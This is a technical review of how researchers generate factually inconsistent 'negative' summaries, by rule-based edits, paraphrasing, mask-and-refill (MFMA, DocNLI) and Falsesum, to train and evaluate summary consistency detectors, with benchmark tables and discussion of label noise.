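# Model-generated negative summaries as an alternative to rule-based corruptions

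## What negative summaries are for, and where rule-made ones fall short

An automatic summarizer produces a short version of a longer text, called the source document. Most current summarizers are abstractive, meaning they write new sentences instead of copying them from the source, and some of those new sentences are wrong. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case. A CNN story about the blues guitarist B.B. King quotes a publicist, Angela Moore, who says that King is back home and resting with his grandchildren. In the machine's summary, it is Moore who is back home and resting with "his grandchildren".

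A summary is factually consistent (many papers say "faithful") when its source document supports everything in it. A negative summary, or negative, is one labeled "inconsistent" in a training set. Researchers can easily make negatives with fixed editing rules, such as swapping a name or negating a verb. They can also have a language model write them, partly to avoid the problems with rule-made negatives.

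Negative summaries have two main uses. One is to train a consistency detector, a classifier that predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source document. The classifier needs both consistent and inconsistent examples, but summarization datasets supply only human-written reference summaries, which researchers usually assume are correct.

The other use of negative summaries is to train the summarizer itself. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in the reference summary but doesn't penalize fluent but false statements. *CLIFF* (2021) addresses this with contrastive learning, which trains the summarizer to distinguish reference summaries from inconsistent ones. Its negatives come partly from edited references and partly from the outputs of summarization systems.

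### Why labeled errors are scarce

Summaries with naturally occurring errors would be the obvious negatives if people could label enough of them. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing the labels but gave up because the workers agreed too little. They cite earlier work that needed 12 annotations per example to reach an agreement of 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then labeled the sentences themselves, 931 for development and 503 for testing.

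Better annotation procedures make human labels more reliable. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) trained their crowd workers, made them pass a qualification test and had them judge one sentence at a time. The majority vote of three workers then agreed with an expert at 0.86, although on only 201 items. Still, the project produced only 2,250 labeled summaries, which is about the usual size. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) report in *SummaC* that a typical dataset has up to two thousand, and note that annotators need a long time to read the entire article first.

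The rarity of natural errors adds to the labeling work. If a summarizer gets 14% of its summaries wrong, someone has to label roughly 7,000 of them to collect 1,000 negatives. Newer models have not removed the problem. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) still justifies making errors artificially on the grounds that natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to annotate. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) likewise attributes the field's reliance on synthetic errors to the shortage of human labels.

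### Error types, datasets and the score

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sort errors by where the wrong material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses or wrongly combines information from the source, while an extrinsic error adds information that is not in the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of each for an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error. A summary saying China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic error, because the article neither supports nor contradicts that claim.

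Summarizers make both intrinsic and extrinsic errors without being told to. Given a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one system in Maynez et al.'s study wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but Khan was only a likely rival. Another system named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel isn't in the article. Extrinsic material can also be true. The human-written reference for this article gives the year of the election, 2016, which the article never mentions. Detectors normally count true additions like this as inconsistent too. That made little difference for the systems of 2020, because more than 90% of their extrinsic additions were false.

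Two news datasets recur throughout this literature, and they behave very differently. CNN/DM, which *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) introduced for summarization, pairs stories from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights that the sites print beside them. For instance, a story about a director leaving a superhero film has three bullets: the director is out, the reason is "creative differences", and the film still has a release date. The training set has about 287,000 pairs, with stories averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53.

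*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) builds XSum from 226,711 BBC articles, removing the introductory sentence of each and using it as the summary. In one example, the summary is that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach, which a reader of the remaining article has to piece together from several paragraphs. About 36% of the words in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

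XSum removes the introduction from each article and uses it as the reference summary, so anything the journalist stated only there is missing from the source document. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the XSum references they checked, so most of the "correct" summaries in this dataset are inconsistent by the definition above.

Researchers mostly score detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

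$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here *TP* counts consistent summaries that the detector passes and *FN* those it wrongly rejects; *TN* counts inconsistent summaries that it rejects and *FP* those it wrongly passes. The formula averages the accuracy on the two classes because their sizes are so unequal. Laban and colleagues report that 85% of the examples in the CNN/DM data that Kryściński and colleagues labeled are consistent. A detector that passes everything therefore gets 85% plain accuracy on this data, but its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A detector that passes 90% of the consistent summaries and rejects 60% of the inconsistent ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%.

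### The FactCC rules

Since they could not buy enough labels, Kryściński and colleagues manufactured them. Their method, FactCC, became the standard example of rule-based corruption. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate it on the sentence "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version". Applied to that sentence, the rules work like this:

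| Rule | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another name from the source document | … over its new **iPhone** 3.0 version |
| Number swap | Replace a number or date with another from the source document | … over its new iPad **10** version |
| Pronoun swap | Replace a pronoun with another of the same grammatical type | … over **her** new iPad 3.0 version |
| Negation | Add "not" after an auxiliary verb, or remove it | Apple has **not** been accused … |
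| Noise | Duplicate or delete words at random | Apple has **has** been accused … |

FactCC adds noise to all training examples, including consistent ones, so that the detector learns to tolerate clumsy machine prose. Unlike the other corruptions, noise does not make an example negative. The consistent examples are unaltered sentences and paraphrases, which FactCC produces by machine-translating a sentence into another language and back. FactCC takes its sentences from the source documents, while later users of the same rules, including Goyal and Durrett, apply them to reference summaries. FactCC produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them negative, at almost no cost per example.

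Kryściński and colleagues based their rules on a study of summarizers' errors, which were mostly incorrect names, numbers and pronouns. The resulting detector was an advance at the time. It used BERT, a pretrained language model, and reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15 on their hand-labeled test set after training on the corrupted sentences, compared with 51.51 after training on a large dataset of logical entailment between sentences and 52.07 after training on fact-checking data. A version of the detector that highlights suspect words caught the Angela Moore error.

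But the rules can produce only certain errors. An entity or number swap takes its replacement from the source document, so the resulting error is always intrinsic, and no rule on the list invents an event. Swapping single words also can't easily produce errors in how statements fit together. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, scientists in the article sequence a virus's DNA first and run successful trials last, but the summary reverses the order. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledged much of this. Most of their detector's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to write as a transformation.

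### How the negatives compare with real errors

In 2021, Goyal and Durrett directly tested whether synthetic negatives resemble the errors that summarizers actually make, and whether a detector trained on synthetic negatives can find real errors. The systems they studied are now old, but few studies since have laid out the problem as clearly.

They first annotated errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading pretrained summarizer at the time, and in 50 CNN/DM summaries from ten systems. They sorted the errors into those about entities, events, other noun phrases and everything else, and split the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic. The sample was small and the annotation somewhat subjective. On 50 summaries that both authors annotated, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time.

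On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic, as one would expect from a model trained on references that themselves add unsupported facts. On CNN/DM, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of those errors were intrinsic, typically from compressing or fusing sentences. One summary sentence used only details from the article but placed two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. The rule-made negatives matched neither pattern, and their event errors came almost entirely from pronoun swaps.

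(The 14% should not be taken as a constant of nature. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 43% of CNN/DM summaries and 92% of XSum summaries. Their CNN/DM figure includes weak older systems, one of which failed 74% of the time, and they count a multi-sentence summary as wrong if any one sentence is, whereas the FactCC data consists of single sentences. BART alone came to 27% on CNN/DM.)

The study also tested an early kind of model-generated negative, based on an idea from Goyal and Durrett (2020), *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. A paraphrasing model's search procedure can return a ranked list of candidates, and those near the bottom are more likely to have drifted from the original meaning. The method compares a low-ranked paraphrase with the input and a known good paraphrase, then marks word relations that appear in neither as errors. Relations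 that also occur in the top-ranked candidate stay unlabeled, since they may well be right. On 100 hand-checked sentence pairs, these automatic labels agreed with human ones 82% of the time.

In 2020, training on a paraphraser's output looked like a clear improvement on training on rule-made errors. A detector trained on randomly swapped words scored 98.5 on more swapped words but only 71.6 on the paraphraser's output. A detector trained on the paraphraser's output scored 90.2 on swapped words and 88.4 on paraphrases. The comparison favored the second detector a little, because its training and test paraphrases came from the same model and were labeled by the same automatic method.

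For the 2021 study, Goyal and Durrett ran reference summaries through the paraphraser and took the tenth-best output as the negative. They made about 40,000 training examples this way for each dataset, and about 50,000 by the FactCC rules. On each set of examples they trained three detectors, all built on the same small pretrained model. The simplest classifies the summary as a whole. The other two classify each dependency arc, a grammatical link between two words such as a verb and its object, and reject the summary if any arc fails. They trained one of these with a label for every arc and the other with only a label for the whole summary, so that it has to infer which arcs are wrong.

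The table gives the range of scores across the three detectors. "Held-out" means fresh negatives made the same way as the training data; "real" means summarizer errors that people labeled.

| Training data | CNN/DM, held-out | CNN/DM, real | XSum, held-out | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC rules | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |
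| 2,000 human-labeled XSum examples | – | 55.9 at best | – | 65.6–78.7 |

Detectors trained on any of the synthetic sets score very well on held-out synthetic data, but the rule-trained ones drop to about 75 on real CNN/DM errors and do barely better than chance on real XSum errors. Laban and colleagues report a similar drop for a FactCC classifier, from 75.9 on its own test set to 59.4 on the FRANK data. A high held-out score is therefore almost no evidence that a detector is useful. Goyal and Durrett also tracked both scores during training and found that the held-out score climbed steadily while the score on real CNN/DM errors fluctuated. Anyone training on synthetic negatives therefore needs at least some human-labeled summaries to know when to stop.

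The paraphrase-based negatives did no better than the rule-made ones. On CNN/DM they did worse with every detector, and on XSum they stayed near chance. Negatives written by a model are therefore not necessarily realistic. A likely explanation is that the paraphraser garbles a single sentence and works without the article, so its errors differ from those a summarizer makes while compressing several hundred words.

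The collapse on XSum may have a second cause, which would affect both rules and paraphrases because both methods treat the reference summary as the consistent example. If about three quarters of XSum references contain unsupported material, the detector is trained on thousands of extrinsic additions labeled "consistent" and then tested on a set where extrinsic additions are the most common error. The experiment does not show how much of the collapse comes from bad negatives and how much from bad positives.

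Human labels did far better with far less data, but the 78.7 came from a detector trained on a label for every arc. Goyal and Durrett could derive those labels only because the annotators had highlighted the offending words. With one label per summary, the arc-based detector reached 70.9 and the whole-summary detector 65.6. Knowing the error's location helped at least as much as the choice of detector. Made-up negatives keep this advantage, since whoever inserts an error knows where it went.

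The human labels did not transfer well between datasets either. The best XSum-trained detector scored 55.9 on CNN/DM, well below the score from rule-made training data. The labels did transfer well between summarizers on the same dataset. For each of four XSum systems, Goyal and Durrett compared a detector trained with that system's summaries to one trained without them, and the scores were within about three points of each other. This suggests that one summarizer's mistakes can substitute for another's when training a detector, but all four systems were trained on XSum, so the result may not extend to a model with a very different training history.

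Finally, the study used its best detector, which was good enough to find real errors, to improve a summarizer without any negatives. The detector marked unsupported words in the XSum references, and BART was then trained only on the remaining words. Seven crowd workers judged each of 50 summaries per system, and the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

### Where model-generated negatives come from

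The 2021 result still shapes the field. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites it in arguing that synthetic negatives miss the errors large language models make, and instead has GPT-4o label summaries that four smaller models really wrote. Others have kept the idea of manufacturing errors and looked for a better manufacturer than a paraphraser. Leaving the paraphraser aside, model-generated negatives now come from four main sources:

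- Mask-and-refill blanks out parts of a reference summary and lets a pretrained model fill the gaps, an approach that *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing* (2022) uses to train a model that repairs faulty summaries.
- A purpose-built generator, as in *Falsesum* (2022), learns to imitate the intrinsic and extrinsic mistakes of summarizers while keeping the style and length of the reference.
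- Existing summarizers, weak ones included, supply faulty summaries for a stronger model to label, which is how *AMRFact* (2023) describes the method of Gekhman and colleagues (2023).
- A large language model can write the error on request: for *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o altered correct texts according to a definition and three examples of each error type, and 82.3% of the results passed an automatic check.

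## Masking a reference summary and letting a model refill it

Mask-and-refill is a close relative of FactCC's entity swap. It also changes a reference summary in a few places and keeps the rest, but a pretrained language model supplies the replacements, so they need not come from the article. The basic procedure is short:

1. Choose some spans in the reference summary, such as names, noun phrases or single words.
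2. Replace each span with a mask, a placeholder that marks a gap.
3. Have a pretrained model fill the gaps.
4. Pair the refilled summary with the source document and label it "inconsistent".

BERT and BART suit this task because they were pretrained on a very similar one, restoring text with pieces missing. The weak point is that a summary labelled as negative may not contain an error, since a good model may fill the gaps correctly. Most of the design choices below are meant to prevent this without producing nonsense.

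### Refilling without the article

The easiest way to keep a model from restoring the correct facts is to withhold the article. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) did this for XSum and for machine translation in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. They masked up to 40% of the words in each reference summary, swapped up to 20% for random words, and had BART rewrite the result. They then used edit distance (the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other) to find the words that had changed, and labeled those as hallucinated. This method labels every word automatically, but the labels are rough because even a harmless synonym counts as an error.

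The detector Zhou and colleagues trained this way was only modestly useful. They tested it on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, using F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that get flagged. It scored between 55 and 66 across the four summarizers, while a crude rule that flags any word with no match or synonym in the article scored between 53 and 64. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the detector's input limit hurt its performance by cutting an average of 158 tokens (words or pieces of words) off the articles. The detector also flagged too many words, marking 49% of those from the best summarizer where the annotators had marked 38%, possibly in part because its training labels treat rewording as error.

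Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, used blind refilling on a much larger scale. DocNLI is a dataset for document-level entailment, the task of deciding whether a document supports a shorter text, which is consistency detection under another name. Part of it comes from existing entailment and question-answering data. The rest comes from three collections of news summaries, CNN/DM among them, whose real summaries the project turned into fakes in three ways:

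- BERT refills eight masked words (verbs, nouns, names or numbers), always with its most likely prediction.
- A rule swaps five named entities for others of the same type, taken from the article or from elsewhere in the summary.
- CTRL, a text generator, replaces one whole sentence and has only the preceding part of the summary to go on.

The two language models never have access to the article. One real summary in the dataset reports that Britain's Serious Fraud Office has dropped an investigation into three businessmen accused of corrupt payments to secure contracts in Iraq. BERT changed "dropped" to "launched", a useful error that none of the FactCC rules could have produced. But it also renamed the agency "The Serious financial Office" and described the corrupt payments as made "to oil contracts".

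With this many edits, the fake summaries are reliably false. Yin and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found none that the document supported. But a classifier the team trained on the summaries alone still did noticeably better than guessing. A detector trained on such data can therefore learn to spot machine-edited prose without ever comparing a summary with its source.

They fixed this by changing the pairings and leaving the fakes as they were. They took a fake summary, had CTRL insert an extra sentence, and used the longer text as the "document" for the original fake, which it does support. They also used fake summaries as documents for real ones, which the fakes do not support. Real and fake texts now occur equally often under both labels, so sounding fake no longer predicts the label. On the finished dataset, a classifier that reads only the summary has an F1 of 22.0, barely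 above the 19.9 of random guessing, while one that also reads the document reaches 61.2. The new pairings help, but they don't bring the fakes any closer to the article, and the dataset still has few subtle errors for training a detector.

### MFMA: masking the article as well

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, show how a refilled summary can drift off topic. Their example is a profile of the football coach Guus Hiddink, who was coaching both Russia and Chelsea at the time. When the model refills the masked summary without the article, the result describes one of "the most respected politicians" in the world, currently the President of Russia, so anyone can reject it by its topic.

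Giving BART the whole article would keep the refilled summary on topic, but BART could then copy the correct information from it. As a compromise, the paper's method, MFMA (Mask-and-Fill with Masked Article), gives BART the article with some of its information masked. In the refilled summary, Hiddink is one of "the most admired managers", has had successful spells at Chelsea and Real Madrid, and is in charge of "the country" until the end of the season. Much of this is true or nearly true, and all of it sounds like football news, but the last claim is wrong because the job that ends with the season is the one at Chelsea.

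The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the CNN/DM training pairs into two random halves.
2. Find the noun phrases and named entities in every article and summary with spaCy, a standard language-processing tool. Mask a share γ_A of them in the article and a share γ_S in the summary.
3. On the first half, train BART to reconstruct the original summary from the masked summary and the masked article, joined into one input.
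4. On the second half, apply the same masking and let the trained BART fill the gaps. Its outputs are the negatives.
5. Train a detector on the negatives from the second half and the untouched reference summaries from the first.

Training in step 3 minimizes the usual loss for text generation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P\left(S_t \mid S_{<t},\, [\bar{S}_{\gamma_S}; \bar{A}_{\gamma_A}]\right)$$

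Here $S_t$ is the token at position *t* of the original summary, $S_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\bar{S}_{\gamma_S}$ and $\bar{A}_{\gamma_A}$ are the masked summary and article. The loss is small when BART assigns a high probability to the true words, so training doesn't reward mistakes. BART becomes as accurate as it can be with masked input, and errors appear wherever the remaining text doesn't determine the missing words. The method needs two halves of the data because BART might reproduce a summary it had trained on from memory, however heavily the summary was masked. Because of this split, the detector never gets a true and a false summary of the same article.

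Lee and colleagues also tried a variant called MSM (Masked Summarization), which drops the masked summary and has a model write a new one from the masked article alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P\left(S_t \mid S_{<t},\, \bar{A}_{\gamma_A}\right)$$

T5-small, another pretrained model, worked better for this than BART. Its outputs are more varied and sloppier because it has no part of the reference to follow.

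### How much to mask, and what

A useful negative must be wrong but stay close to the article, and these requirements conflict. The table illustrates this with a CNN story about Tropical Storm Andrea, which says that the storm is moving north at 6 mph and that forecasters expect little change in its strength over the next 48 hours. BART refilled the story's summary after Lee and colleagues masked 60% of the summary's spans and varied the share masked in the article.

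| Article spans masked | Storm alert | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | warning for parts of the Florida coast | little change in strength for 48 hours |
| 40% | warning for parts of the Florida coast | little change in strength for 48 hours |
| 60% | watch for the west coast of Florida | little change in strength for 48 hours |
| 80% | warning for parts of the East Coast | significant increase in strength on Thursday |
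| 100% | watch for the west coast of Florida | "a hurricane watch in effect" for the East Coast |
| No article at all | warning for parts of the Carolinas | little change in strength "for the Carolines" |

At 40% masking, BART restored everything but misspelled the storm's name as "Andea". Every fact in this summary is right, yet it would enter the training set as a negative, which is an instance of label noise (examples with wrong labels). At 60%, the text is still nearly the same as the reference. The first clear error appears at 80%, where the summary predicts an increase in strength that the article contradicts, but it also has the storm moving at "12 mph (6 mph)". With every noun phrase and entity in the article masked, the summary is incoherent and ends with "The center of the storm forms." At 40%, MSM made the subtle and realistic mistake of putting the storm near Fort Myers instead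 of Tampa, but it also wrote that the storm "is in effect" for the west coast of Florida.

One story isn't enough to determine the best ratios, so Lee and colleagues trained a detector for every combination of the two from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. They compared the detectors on the validation sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labeled by hand. The best detector came from masking 0.6 of the article's spans and 0.8 of the summary's. (The 60% row in the table seems to change too little because it leaves more of the summary intact than this.) The search measures label noise only through its effect on the detector and does not count how many of the negatives are actually wrong.

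They also used BERTScore to measure how similar the negatives were to the references. BERTScore compares two texts through a language model's representations of their words and gives identical texts a score of 1. Detectors did best when the similarity was around 0.8, and a single-peaked curve fitted the results fairly well (R² = 0.74). When they generated four negatives per article, detectors did best with a medium amount of difference among the four. However, I would not count these as three separate findings.

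Heavier masking makes the negatives both less similar to the reference and more varied, so all three results come from the same search.

*AMRFact* uses the two requirements as a filter that works on negatives from any source. It discards a negative if it follows from the reference summary or strays too far from the article. Filtering FactCC's data this way raised the average balanced accuracy of a detector trained on it from 57.4 to 65.8.

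What is masked matters even more than how much. The MFMA detector averages a balanced accuracy of 73.9 on CNN/DM when noun phrases and entities are masked, 58.6 with single tokens, and 53.5 with whole sentences, which is hardly better than guessing. Lee and colleagues point to Goyal and Durrett's finding that many summarizer errors involve entities and noun phrases. Another, simpler reason is probably that many single tokens are words like "of" or half of a name, which BART can restore from grammar and spelling alone, while a missing sentence leaves it free to write almost anything.

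### Whether the detectors improve

Lee and colleagues compared the training sets by training the same pretrained classifier, ELECTRA, on each with the same settings. They tested the resulting classifiers on human-labeled summaries from four CNN/DM benchmarks and three XSum benchmarks. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| Training data | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC rules | 68.2 | 61.2 |
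| DocNLI | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Plain refilling, no article | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| MSM (masked article only) | 69.7 | 53.6 |
| MFMA | 73.9 | 60.9 |

Plain refilling did worse than rule-based corruptions on both datasets, by 5.4 and 6.7 points. As with Goyal and Durrett's paraphrases, having a language model write the errors did not in itself improve results. DocNLI did better than plain refilling, but it also contains entity swaps and human-written examples, so BERT's contribution is hard to judge from its score.

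MFMA beats plain refilling by 11 points on CNN/DM. Some of that gain may come from training rather than from masking the article, because MFMA first trained BART to reconstruct news summaries, while plain refilling used BART without further training.

MFMA's lead over the rules also varies by benchmark. On the test set of Kryściński and colleagues, MFMA scores 84.5 and the rules 71.3. On the other three CNN/DM benchmarks, MFMA averages 70.4, the rules 67.2 and DocNLI 67.8. MFMA's lead over the rules is therefore about three points on those three, compared with more than five across all four. The tuning probably favored MFMA on the first test set, which comes from the same labeling project as the validation sentences used to choose the masking ratios. A three-point gain on the others is still worth having. For example, the MFMA detector caught an error that the rule-trained detector missed,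 in a summary saying that 147 people "are in critical condition" after an attack in Kenya. According to the article, the attack killed 147 people and left 19 in critical condition.

None of this gain reached XSum. The FactCC rules, DocNLI and MFMA all score within a point of each other, and each scores highest on one of the three benchmarks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to making their negatives only from CNN/DM, whereas DocNLI draws on more varied data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the FactCC rules were also applied to CNN/DM text and did equally well. A classifier trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with no summaries, also matched MFMA's 60.9. Whatever a detector learns about CNN/DM from MFMA's more natural errors does not seem to help it with the much freer XSum summaries.

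All these detectors are small by current standards. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compares newer detectors on six tasks, including summarization and translation. AlignScore, a 2023 detector whose training data include some refilled text, has an overall F1 of 0.595 at finding sentences with errors, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5-mini given only a prompt. On summarization alone, though, MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic data, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, so detectors trained this way can evidently still compete with a general-purpose model on this task.

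### An outside test of MFMA's negatives

Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, used MFMA's negatives for a different purpose, to test whether 23 language models score a true summary higher than a false one. The score measures how much more probable the summary becomes when the model is given the article, averaged over the summary's tokens. Refilling doesn't always introduce an error, so the team read the MFMA outputs and kept only those that were inconsistent with the article.

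The surviving negatives were easy for models, which ranked the true summary higher between 85% and 100% of the time. On errors that real summarizers had made on XSum, BLOOM, one of the largest models tested, did so only 72.4% of the time, and its accuracy on FactCC's crude edits was about the same. The rule-based negatives were therefore harder for BLOOM than the model-generated ones, the opposite of what MFMA's design would suggest.

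This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Tam and colleagues masked 0.8 of the article's entities and 0.6 of the summary's, the reverse of the best ratios, and the storm example shows how hiding more of the article weakens the refilled summary's connection to it. Second, ranking two summaries by probability is a different task from training a detector on them. FactCC's edits may have been hard to rank for reasons unrelated to their facts, because Tam and colleagues suspect that clumsy wording distorts this score. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fluent negatives are difficult.

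### Keeping the full article and still getting an error

In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) give BART the whole article and get wrong refills by skipping its most probable answers. They first train BART to fill in missing subjects, objects and relations in sentences from the articles, with the rest of the article as context. They keep the reference summaries out of this training so that BART can't memorize their phrases. Then they mask one phrase at a time in a reference summary, have BART rank candidate replacements by probability, and use those ranked 5th to 15th. Because BART has the article, its top candidates are likely to be correct, while the lower ones tend to be phrases of the same kind that fit the sentence but make it false. In a manual check of 500 examples, more than 90% of the replacements were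 wrong.

This is the same idea as Goyal and Durrett's low-ranked paraphrases, but the model has the article as input and changes only one phrase. It produced 1.2 million negatives for CNN/DM and 0.7 million for XSum. Balachandran and colleagues used them to train a corrector for faulty summaries, so their results can't be compared directly with MFMA's detector scores. On BART's XSum summaries, a corrector trained on rule-made errors lowered the score from the FactCC detector from 21.9 to 7.0, while the one trained on refilled errors raised it to 23.9. That improvement is small, and FactCC has known blind spots. The gains were much larger on the output of older XSum systems, in one case from 22.3 to 50.4.

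Refilled summaries also serve as negatives for training summarizers, as in CLIFF, and Falsesum adds control over the type of error. The newest methods largely do without the mask, because a large language model can follow an instruction to replace a phrase with something false. *TrueBrief* (2026) has a model find the named entities in a good summary and replace some of them with related but false values. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) prompts the model to keep replacements as small as possible and change less than 30% of the text, whereas Lee and colleagues controlled the amount of change by tuning mask ratios.

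## Choosing the type and place of the error

Mask-and-refill gives little control over the type of error. The refilled summary may misrepresent what the article says, add information the article doesn't contain, or turn out to be true. Training a detector on a particular kind of error requires a generator that can produce that kind on demand. The obvious way to train such a generator is with a large collection of wrong summaries, which the field lacks.

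### Learning to err from correct summaries

*Falsesum* gets around this by training a model to rebuild true summaries from a pile of phrases, then taking the right phrases out of the pile once training is over. The preparation has four steps:

1. PredPatt, a program that analyzes grammar, splits the article and the reference summary into predicates (what happened, usually the main verb) and arguments (who, to whom, where or how). "Jo plans to give Alex apples" yields the predicate "plans to give" and the arguments "Jo", "Alex" and "apples".
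2. Falsesum drops one argument at random from each such group and puts the main word of each phrase into its dictionary form, as in "plan to give". It then shuffles the phrases into two lists, one of predicates and one of arguments.
3. Blanks replace randomly chosen predicates and arguments in one sentence of the reference summary. A label on each blank reserves it for a predicate or an argument.
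4. A randomly chosen code, "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", completes the input.

The pretrained model T5-base then learns to restore the original sentence. Training raises the probability

$$P(S^{+} \mid \text{predicates},\ \text{arguments},\ M,\ c)$$

where $S^{+}$ is the reference sentence, *M* the version with blanks and *c* the code.

One reference sentence reads "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." The version with blanks keeps only "federal fraud charges". Under the intrinsic code, the training lists contain both missing phrases and others from the article, such as "many children" and "face". T5 learns to pick the phrases that make the most plausible sentence and to repair their grammar. To make a negative, Falsesum deletes the two correct phrases from the lists. T5 then fills the blanks from the remaining phrases and writes "Many of the children face federal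 fraud charges."

Under the extrinsic code, the correct phrases are missing from the lists during training too. T5 therefore has to generate words it cannot copy, such as the end of "The Alliance is pressing for action at the climate change conference", and so learns to invent plausible material. In the negative made from that sentence, the Alliance "is planning to impose limits on emissions".

To make the errors more reliable, Falsesum also removes phrases that share a main word with a deleted one, since the article may repeat a correct phrase in other words, for example "The Queen of England" where the summary has "The Queen". To make them more subtle, it drops the adjectives and adverbs from 10% of the correct phrases, cutting "recently elected prime minister" to "minister". T5 has to fill in the missing words from context, so it learns to add wrong modifiers as well as wrong names.

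Falsesum trains T5 on 394,774 sentences from CNN/DM summaries and makes negatives from another 262,692. A manual check of 200 negatives found that T5 controlled the place of the error more reliably than its type. It put the new material in the right place 94% to 95% of the time. It followed the intrinsic code 94% of the time but the extrinsic code only 65%, probably because copying from the lists is easier than inventing something. Between 81% and 86% of the negatives were actually wrong.

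The quality of the negatives varies a lot. A believable one comes from a story about guitars stolen from Tom Petty's band. The reference dates three of the instruments to the 1960s, and the negative moves the band's induction into the Rock & Roll Hall of Fame to that decade. But a sentence about how long the footballer Luis Suarez took to get his first assist for Barcelona became "Luis Suarez took three minutes to ignite symbolism", combining two phrases that happened to be in the lists.

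### What the detector gains

*Falsesum* tests its negatives by adding them to MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled for entailment, and training the classifier RoBERTa-base on the mixture. The competing datasets also contribute 100,000 examples each, and every score is an average over five training runs. The Ranksum score is how often the detector ranks a consistent summary first among five candidates. The other three benchmarks use balanced accuracy.

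| Added to MNLI | FactCC test set | Ranksum | QAGS | SummEval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.93 | 51.40 | 52.73 | 48.75 | 51.43 |
| DocNLI | 58.13 | 53.58 | 57.10 | 52.59 | 55.35 |
| FactCC rules | 73.87 | 67.29 | 73.50 | 60.04 | 69.02 |
| Falsesum | 83.52 | 72.90 | 75.05 | 65.18 | 74.17 |

(The four scores for the FactCC rules actually average 68.7, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

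Falsesum scores about five points higher overall than the FactCC rules, using summaries from the same dataset. The lead is almost ten points on the FactCC test set but only 1.5 on QAGS, the one benchmark here that includes XSum summaries. A detector trained on MNLI alone reaches 66.63 by comparing each summary sentence with every article sentence and keeping the best match. This takes far more computation per summary, but it needs no negative summaries and comes within three points of the FactCC rules.

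DocNLI's low score is odd, because Lee and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the FactCC rules. They trained a different classifier on DocNLI alone, whereas the training data here mixes a sample of it with MNLI. The ranking of training sets evidently depends a good deal on the training setup.

Part of Falsesum's advantage comes from its performance on summaries that copy most of their wording from the article. The detector trained on the FactCC rules tends to label these accurate whether or not they are, and it does little better than guessing on one group with very high overlap, where Falsesum's lead is greatest. Falsesum's intrinsic negatives recombine phrases from the article, so a detector trained on them can't rely on shared wording as a sign that a summary is accurate.

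The study then removed parts of the data, keeping the total at 100,000 examples:

- Without the intrinsic negatives, the overall score fell by 5.03 points, to 69.14, about the level of the FactCC rules.
- Without the extrinsic negatives, it fell by 2.22.
- When the data included either the true or the false version of a summary but never both, it fell by 1.06.

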